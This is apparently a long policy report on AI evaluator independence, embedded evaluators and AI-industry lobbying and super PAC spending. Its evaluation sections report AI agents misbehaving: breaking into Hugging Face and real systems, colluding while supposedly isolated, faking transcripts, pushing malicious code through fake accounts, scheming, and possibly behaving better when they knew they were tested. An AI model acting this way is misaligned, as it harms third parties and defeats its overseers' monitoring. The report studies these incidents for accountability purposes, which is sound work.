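Critics of METR have a less direct kind of funding in mind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. Two days later, in a long post on X, Bass (2026) called for Congress to investigate Anthropic's finances. His argument about METR has three premises and a conclusion:

1. METR relies on a small group of funders, above all Good Ventures.
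2. Those funders' wealth rests on Anthropic's success.
3. This dependence biases METR's findings.
4. Therefore METR is not a third party.

The claim that METR relies on Good Ventures looks weak. METR's list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and AISI, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor got about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since deliberately diversified its funding. Some money could still reach it indirectly. METR thanks Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list ends with "many others" and gives no sums, so outsiders can't calculate how much of METR's budget comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. METR could settle this by publishing each large donor's share.

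The premise fits some other groups much better, including Redwood Research. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that SaferAI, which grades 12 companies on their safety practices, gets most of its funding from Jaan Tallinn, has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board and publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings, although SaferAI has cut the company's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5.

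Bass puts Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic at more than $7 billion, most of the foundation's portfolio, and suggests that METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did. Even if his figure is right, the suggestion is exaggerated. Good Ventures already had almost $8 billion in mid-2024, and Bass says the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025. Losing it would leave the foundation roughly as rich as it was in mid-2024, though its other AI shares would probably fall too. Pew and British taxpayers don't depend on Anthropic.

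The claim that dependence biases findings is plausible, since company-sponsored drug trials produce more favourable results. But drug companies pay the researchers directly, while any money from Anthropic's investors reaches METR through several other organisations, and nobody has measured whether such distant ties matter. Bass also thinks METR's backers profit from public fear of AI. His theory would explain a lenient review as METR protecting Anthropic and a harsh one as METR spreading fear, so nothing METR published could count as evidence against it.

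His statement that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll" is therefore false. That doesn't make METR independent, however, and other critics have better arguments.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises concerns about METR that don't depend on who its donors are. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR has too few staff to check a company of Anthropic's size, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

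*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the same names recur across the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR. For example, Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

METR's staff helped to write AEF-1, an independence standard for evaluators, according to a METR progress report (2025). *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists the standard's gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It is lenient about family and friends, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. The gap on job offers is the most worrying, because a developer can pay far more than a non-profit, and also the easiest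 to close. Evaluators could bar anyone negotiating a job with a developer from working on its assessment, and make staff wait a year before joining a company they have assessed.

METR replies that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would leave hardly any evaluators, so it would be hard to ask for much more on friendships. But METR could move out of the shared building and keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off assessments of Anthropic.

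### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what the public saw

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, on different terms. In May 2026, it examined the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests of the model.

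METR's review of 20 October covered misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback.

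METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The finding about monitoring is probably the review's most useful, since nobody relying on the public version could have worked it out.

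Two further METR publications, on 5 November, showed a similar gap between the public and private evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

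METR's staff had much deeper access for its other publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material, which is far better than a silent redaction. Still, readers have to take METR's word for much of this assessment, whereas the lightweight October review was published in full.

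Outside scrutiny can also help before an evaluator finds anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

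### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let in outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR and has since joined it. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

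The investigators worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, though METR estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense. The other terms were much more restrictive:

- OpenAI first planned a visit of two days, then invited the team back twice when the data proved too limited.
- The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as the incident. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on its own research computers.
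- The team couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers.
- With so little time, the team relied on GPT-5.6 to read transcripts. That model had played a small part in the incident, and it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too kindly.
- OpenAI could redact the report. Except where the report notes otherwise, it removed nothing important to the conclusions.

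Even so, the findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 7% of the transcripts the team examined were fake. The public knows much more than it would from OpenAI's account alone.

But the company chose which week would be examined. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates without needing an invitation from the airline, and the airline can't choose which part of the flight the board examines. An attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company deserves a similarly independent investigation.

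### What critical findings prove

Critical findings are good evidence against the strongest accusation, that evaluators simply publish what companies want. METR has criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI has disagreed with Anthropic in public. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI test, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models knowing that they were in a test.

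Company-funded evaluators publish criticism too. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice not to release an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. The finding was harsh, but publishing it carried fairly little risk for Anthropic because it concerned a version the company didn't release.

Criticism doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent, because outsiders don't see what it softened or left out. A company may also tolerate a lot of criticism of its methods if the evaluator agrees that the risk is low. METR agreed that it was low in all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here, perhaps because it really was. So nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to release, though the finding about the early warning threshold came closest to that.

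Comparisons between companies would be better evidence of whether donors influence evaluators' results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. If evaluators with different funders gave the same four companies similar results, it would be hard to attribute those results to any one donor's influence.

### Remedies from financial auditing

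Accountants have dealt with these problems for decades, usually after a disaster. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the partner in charge of the audit to step aside after five years.

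A ban on other services would be the easiest of these rules to copy. The AI Evaluator Forum says in its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that evaluators working inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's choice of Accenture seems to fail this test. In December 2025, the consulting firm announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude and help clients adopt it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and may well meet that criterion. But it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, so Anthropic should adopt the stricter rule.

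The best evidence for pooled fees and assigned auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether an AI model is scheming.

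Developers could pay into a similar pool. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $16 million in the first half of 2026. A public body could then pay evaluators and assign them to companies, so that evaluators would not have to please developers to get work. With so few qualified evaluators, the body would assign them more by rotation than at random, but developers would still not choose their own evaluators.

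Rotating evaluators is harder to justify. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, but evidence that this improves audits is mixed. An AI evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and each new team with deep access adds a risk of leaks. It would be better to have two or three evaluators at once and rotate the people who lead each assessment.

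### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In October, six METR staff got company equipment, desks and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The lack of a veto is an improvement, since Anthropic held one over the October review.

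*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to slow down the most advanced development.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking law at the University of Wyoming, rejected the comparison in a CNBC report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank supervisors can stop a line of business, remove managers or close the bank, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill argued that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

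Her criticism was of the September plan, and it is right. The November outline addresses part of it by also giving the government power to block risky training. Evaluators don't need that power themselves if they can report to somebody who has it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds other useful protections, including direct contact with the company's board, time limits on redactions, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

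Evaluators disagree about how much their own judgement can settle. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then publicly verify or falsify. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks this is premature because companies don't yet make claims that anyone could cleanly check, and the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is very young. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that more people can argue about it. Her case is stronger for now, because when experts have no settled method, the opinion of six evaluators embedded at Anthropic is a poor substitute for evidence that hundreds of researchers could examine. Embedded evaluators are most useful for evidence that has to stay secret.

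Amodei's proposal also revived the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Permanent evaluators, like licensing, would be harder for smaller rivals to afford, and Hill acknowledged that constant supervision has this effect in banking. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by covering only the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for embedded evaluators in September, so the idea doesn't favour Anthropic over its main competitors, though it could favour all of them over newcomers.

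A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic is better evidence for the charge than METR's donors are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it would override so much state law that it might be no better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. If Congress does write embedded evaluators into law, it should let a public body choose them and pay them from a levy, so that Anthropic would have to give access to evaluators it didn't pick.

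## Lobbying and election spending

AI companies and their critics both spend heavily to influence Congress, which would have to pass any federal law on AI, including one on outside evaluators. They pay lobbyists to persuade current lawmakers and buy advertisements to influence who is elected next. US law requires them to disclose much of this spending, but money can pass through several organisations before it pays for an advertisement, and the public can often see only some of those organisations.

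### Four routes for one dollar

Suppose an AI company wants to spend a dollar on defeating a safety bill.

If a company hires a registered lobbyist, the quarterly lobbying report names the company and usually the bill, but doesn't show whether the company supports or opposes it. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to register, so a chief executive can have dinner with a senator without appearing in any lobbying report.

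A super PAC must report both its donors and its advertising to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, but on different schedules. In the last weeks before an election, it must report new advertising within 24 hours, but it can leave the donors' names for its next regular report. Regular reports are quarterly or monthly, with extra ones around elections, as shown by the checkboxes on *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed by an unrelated committee, VPAC: Victors, Not Victims. In 2026 the last report before the general election covered gifts up to 14 October, so someone who gave $10 million on 20 October could stay anonymous until December.

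This delay also affected AI-related political funding. Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, had spent $400,000 on a Senate candidate in South Carolina by mid-October, although its latest report showed no donations. Hashim and Irwin (2026) inferred in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it must have raised the money after the reporting period ended on 30 September.

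The third route produces dark money. The company gives money to a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which passes it to a super PAC, and the public can usually see only the non-profit's name. In an example from outside AI, Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that a cluster of Democratic super PACs received at least $26 million from a non-profit that had existed for only a few weeks.

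The fourth route can hide who receives a super PAC's money. A super PAC that pays an advertising agency must name the agency in its filing. If it pays a newly created company, which then hires the agency, the filing may show only the new company. When money takes both the third and fourth routes, the public sees neither who gave it nor who finally received it.

### What lobbying costs

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Meta reported about $26 million, but that total also covers child safety, competition law and many other issues. Safety groups that register, such as the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, generally report far smaller sums. Lobbying reports list the issues without dividing the total between them, so they don't show how much a company like Meta spends on AI policy.

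Some companies also run traditional PACs, which collect limited donations from employees and give limited sums to candidates. According to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tracker built on FEC filings, Google's PAC gave campaigns $893,000 in the 2026 election cycle, Amazon's $859,000, Microsoft's $587,000 and Anthropic's $62,000.

All of this is small compared with what AI donors put into super PACs and non-profits.

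### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws such as California's SB 53. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million in 2025. They also include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the two men gave $25 million each. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the network.

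Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and campaign for stronger safeguards. Anthropic is its best-known backer.

Both networks have separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. The table uses PaidForPolitics' figures for outside spending up to 11 November 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big, $19.7 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $18.9 million |
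| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values PAC, $7.9 million |
| Total | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Largest single race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |

AI super PACs of all kinds, including smaller groups, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan takes from the writer Molly White's tracker. In *Tech Influence Watch*, White warns against adding up donations, PAC receipts and election spending, because they are the same money at different stages. For example, Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, which spent nearly all of it on advertising, so counting both the transfer and the advertising would give a total of nearly $40 million.

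The published totals are hard to reconcile even without this mistake. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) puts Leading the Future's funding at $125 million and its disbursements at about $52 million. That should have left about $73 million, but Stan reports that the network ended the election with just over $20 million. Pledges that were never paid could explain part of the gap. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

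Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose primary funder also supports AI safety groups, so their view that Leading the Future was in "dire straits" deserves some caution. But their report that the group raised nothing in the third quarter comes from the group's own FEC filing.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First's money is harder to trace because most of it passes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic announced the gifts, although the law didn't require it to.

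*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend Anthropic's money on elections. One possible reason is that federal law bars government contractors from giving to super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC.

Koltai found that Public First Action gave $24.3 million to three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. If Anthropic's condition applies to the whole $40 million, all of the $24.3 million must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action doesn't have to name. If it applies to only one of the gifts, some of Anthropic's money may have paid for campaign advertisements.

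The condition also restricts less than it seems to. Suppose a non-profit has $30 million and plans to spend $10 million on research and lobbying and $20 million on elections. If it received a new $10 million gift that it couldn't use on elections, it could spend the gift on research and lobbying and all of its original $30 million on elections.

Tax law strengthens this effect. Election work can't be a 501(c)(4) group's primary activity, and tax lawyers commonly take this to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. Every dollar Public First Action spends on other things therefore raises the amount it may spend on elections.

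The condition probably still has some value, because Public First Action's staff know from it what Anthropic wants, and Anthropic has grounds to complain if they ignore it. But outsiders can't check whether the group complied. Its tax return for 2026 may not appear until late 2027, and won't show which gifts paid for which spending. Anthropic could help by publishing the gift agreements and by making any further money conditional on Public First Action naming its other large donors.

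### The two Delaware companies

Leading the Future's donors are mostly publicly known, but it is much less clear who receives its money. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter election rules, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

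By the time of the FEC complaint, the super PAC Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. Another super PAC, American Mission, had reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertisements. Both companies gave mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

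The legal question is whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real vendors. A political committee has to report whom it pays and for what, but it doesn't normally have to list the subvendors its vendors pay in turn, such as a film crew hired by its advertising agency. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the committee must report subvendors too when the vendor is a shell that exists to keep their names out of the filing. The Center considers it inconceivable that two unknown new companies provided such a wide range of services themselves.

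Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, and they may be. The complaint shows that the arrangement looks like a shell, but it doesn't show who did the work or what the contracts required. A new company could employ experienced staff, although that wouldn't explain why both super PACs needed a new company on the same day.

Payments continued after the complaint. By late October, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's reporting.

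Vendors' names help to show whether a super PAC is obeying the most important restriction on it, the ban on coordinating with candidates. A campaign and a super PAC can coordinate through a shared consultant, who passes on the campaign's plans, and outsiders can't look for one without knowing who the consultants are. Disclosure might also embarrass the vendors. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that they may not want the public to know that they work against AI regulation, or may fear losing clients in one party if they work for a network that supports both.

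The FEC hasn't decided the case, and in late October it couldn't, because it didn't have the four commissioners it needs to act on complaints. A full commission might not have helped much, since in 2022 its members split over a similar complaint about the Trump campaign's 2020 spending and closed the case. Federal law allows a complainant to sue the FEC if it hasn't acted within 120 days. For this complaint, that period ended in early September, too late for a lawsuit to realistically produce the names before the election.

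Under Bovens's definition of accountability, super PACs have an obligation to explain their conduct, but the forum they answer to currently cannot pass judgment or impose consequences. Voters and journalists can still use the information that super PACs disclose.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most voters will never read an FEC filing. They see the name of the super PAC at the end of an advertisement it paid for, and they can't tell from a name like "American Mission" or "Jobs and Democracy" that AI money is involved.

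Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns about candidates in the midterms and concluded that the networks' advertisements "often do not mention AI at all". Leading the Future paid for advertising in which Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and for advertising in which American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

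Public First did the same thing. In Texas, its super PACs supported both a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred. The PACs' messages about Trump also varied with the audience. Neither of the advertisements Koltai shows for these candidates mentions AI.

This could be innocent, since campaigns talk about whatever moves voters and AI regulation may not have been the most persuasive topic in Utah. But the networks might also have expected voters to dislike the source of the money. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, commissioned the poll, and people probably overstate how much such facts would affect their vote. Still, the same reaction would also hurt candidates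 who get help from Guardrails Alliance.

Naming funders in the advertisements themselves would do more to inform voters than improving the filings. California requires many advertisements in state elections to name the largest funders of the committee that paid for them. A federal version would need to require the names of the original funders behind any intermediate committees. Otherwise, an American Mission advertisement would list only Leading the Future as its funder.

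### The Alex Bores race

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Think Big spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First's network spent $15.0 million supporting him, more than half of its super PACs' total election spending. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, which counts against the view that money decides elections. The result also gave Leading the Future little of what it wanted, since Lasher, like Bores, had campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

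Leading the Future may also have been trying to influence politicians outside the Bores race. Sledge describes how Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, built up a huge fund in 2024 and punished candidates who opposed the industry, so that other politicians would hesitate to write a bill. If any lawmaker dropped an AI bill after watching the Bores race, that decision would not appear in any filing.

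### What the money bought in November

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's network backed a Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending on the race at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts just under $4.1 million of AI money.

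Other AI groups also did badly. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Public First's record was mixed. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel.

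These results are poor evidence about the effect of AI money. Democrats did well that night, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway.

The networks' success rates aren't good evidence either. PaidForPolitics found that 69% of the $6.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs had spent in general-election races with a called result backed the winner, as did 77% of Public First's $1.1 million. But a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races with a likely or clear favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

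Money spent on a safe candidate can still buy gratitude, and perhaps a meeting. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman. He co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so the spending is hard to explain as support for light regulation. The public can use the filings to see which lawmakers each network helped, and compare that with how those lawmakers vote over the next two years. This may be the most valuable use of the filings, provided that somebody makes the comparison.

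Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he meant that it was not winning elections, the results mostly support his claim. It is too early to tell whether the money will affect legislation in the new Congress.

### Groups with unknown donors

Leading the Future also has a non-profit ally, Build American AI. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says Build American AI paid social media influencers for advertisements that didn't disclose who funded them. It cites research by the Midas Project alleging that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site that used AI bots posing as reporters to collect damaging material about safety advocates. Both accusations come from opponents, but Build American AI could easily answer the one about influencers by publishing its contracts and donors.

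Innovation Council Action, which promotes President Trump's AI agenda, hasn't disclosed its donors either. It belongs to neither of the two large networks, so comparing only those two leaves it out.

Newer groups on the safety side have also become significant. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending in October. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations that month and had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. That money reached voters through another committee, so a viewer would have to follow at least two filings to connect an advertisement with Public First.

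### Are both sides equally opaque?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two networks as parts of one campaign, in which a tiny group of companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. Grouping them is fair as a criticism of how much influence rich donors have, but disclosure needs checking separately for each network, because the same questions have different answers.

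| Question | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public name the donors behind its super PACs? | Mostly yes, from FEC filings | Mostly no, because Public First Action is the listed donor |
| Have donors disclosed more than the law requires? | Little sign of it | Anthropic announced its $40 million |
| Can the public see which vendors its super PACs use? | Mostly no, if the complaint is right | The Campaign Legal Center's complaint makes no allegation against it |
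| Does it have a non-profit that can keep donors private? | Yes, Build American AI | Yes, Public First Action |
| Do its advertisements make the AI connection clear? | Often not | Often not |

Leading the Future is more open about its funding sources. Public First seems more open about its spending, although the lack of a complaint against it is only weak evidence of good practice. The two groups' advertisements are about equally uninformative.

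For most voters, the donors matter more than the vendors because a politician might later serve the donors' interests. On that basis, Public First has the more serious disclosure gap, even though Leading the Future is the one accused of breaking the law. Anthropic's announcements close part of the gap, but they don't identify the other donors to Public First Action, some of whom could work at Anthropic, own shares in it or compete with it.

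This is awkward for a network that wants AI companies to disclose more. Even without a new law or a working FEC, Public First Action could publicly name everyone who gives it more than, say, $10,000, and Leading the Future could do the same for the firms that Lantern and Summit Ridge paid.

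## Arguments for high public accountability

Public First Action has no legal duty to name its donors, so anyone who thinks it should name them needs a reason other than the law. Four main arguments support holding organisations that try to shape AI to a higher standard than the law requires.

### Imposed risk

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a risk of grave harm without their consent owes them reasons and a way to object.
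2. Frontier developers expose the public to such a risk.
3. The public hasn't consented to it.
4. Therefore, frontier developers owe the public reasons and a way to object.

Developers can't easily deny the second premise, since Anthropic warns of catastrophic risks in its own prospectus. People who sign up for a chatbot may consent to some risk to themselves, but they can't consent to the risk of a pandemic on their neighbours' behalf. Hugging Face did not consent to take part in OpenAI's hacking test.

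However, people routinely impose risks on others without their consent, as drivers do on pedestrians. Society deals with this through traffic laws and compensation after accidents, so a developer that obeys the law and pays for any damage might seem to owe nothing more.

The comparison fails because no company could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed millions. The only remedy is prevention, and lawmakers can't write good preventive rules about a danger that only the company understands. The developer therefore owes an explanation, at least to lawmakers. People could object through a public comment period before a company weakens its safety framework, or through a right to complain to a regulator that has to reply. The developer doesn't have to give every person a veto, which would make almost any activity impossible.

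### Claims that outsiders can't check

1. People with money or status at stake tend to judge evidence in their own favour, often without noticing.
2. Developers have both at stake in whether their models are safe.
3. Outsiders can't check most of developers' safety claims from public information.
4. People shouldn't have to accept a grave risk because of a claim that only interested parties have checked.
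5. Therefore, developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety.

METR's October review of Anthropic supports the third premise, because METR needed unpublished examples to judge the company's monitoring.

A critic could reply that outside judges know less than insiders and also have interests, so ruling out everyone with an interest would leave nobody to judge. For example, an evaluator that never found anything alarming might struggle to raise money, and one that depends on a company for access might be too lenient.

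Adding an outside evaluator improves on the company's judgment alone, even if both are biased, as long as their biases differ. A company that wants to sell a model and an evaluator that wants attention for its warnings are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement that the model is safe is better evidence than either opinion alone. If outsiders know too little to judge the model, the company can disclose more.

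### Mistakes that a close-knit field misses

1. People who share funders, colleagues and assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes.
2. Many AI organisations share all three.
3. Outsiders can catch some of these mistakes, but only if they can see the work.
4. Therefore, AI organisations should let outsiders see and criticise their work.

If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time, and they miss it independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a blind spot and always miss it together, the figure is still 20%, so the second and third reviewers don't help catch it.

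Outside scrutiny has helped expose mistakes, including Greenpeace's overestimate of the oil on the Brent Spar and the break-in that Anthropic's first search missed.

However, experts in every field share assumptions, often because the assumptions are right. Aircraft engineers wouldn't design better wings by consulting people who doubt aerodynamics, and answering uninformed critics takes time away from real work.

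Aircraft engineers' assumptions have held up over millions of flights, though. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether an advanced AI model will escape human control, so a statistician or security engineer from outside the field is more likely to notice something important than they would be in aviation. An organisation can also publish its reasoning and pay a few capable people to look for flaws in it, without having to answer everyone.

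### Parity

1. People who ask others to follow a rule should follow it themselves in similar situations.
2. Safety groups and their funders ask AI companies to disclose their money, conflicts of interest and decisions.
3. Safety groups and funders also try to influence AI, and also have money, conflicts of interest and decisions to disclose.
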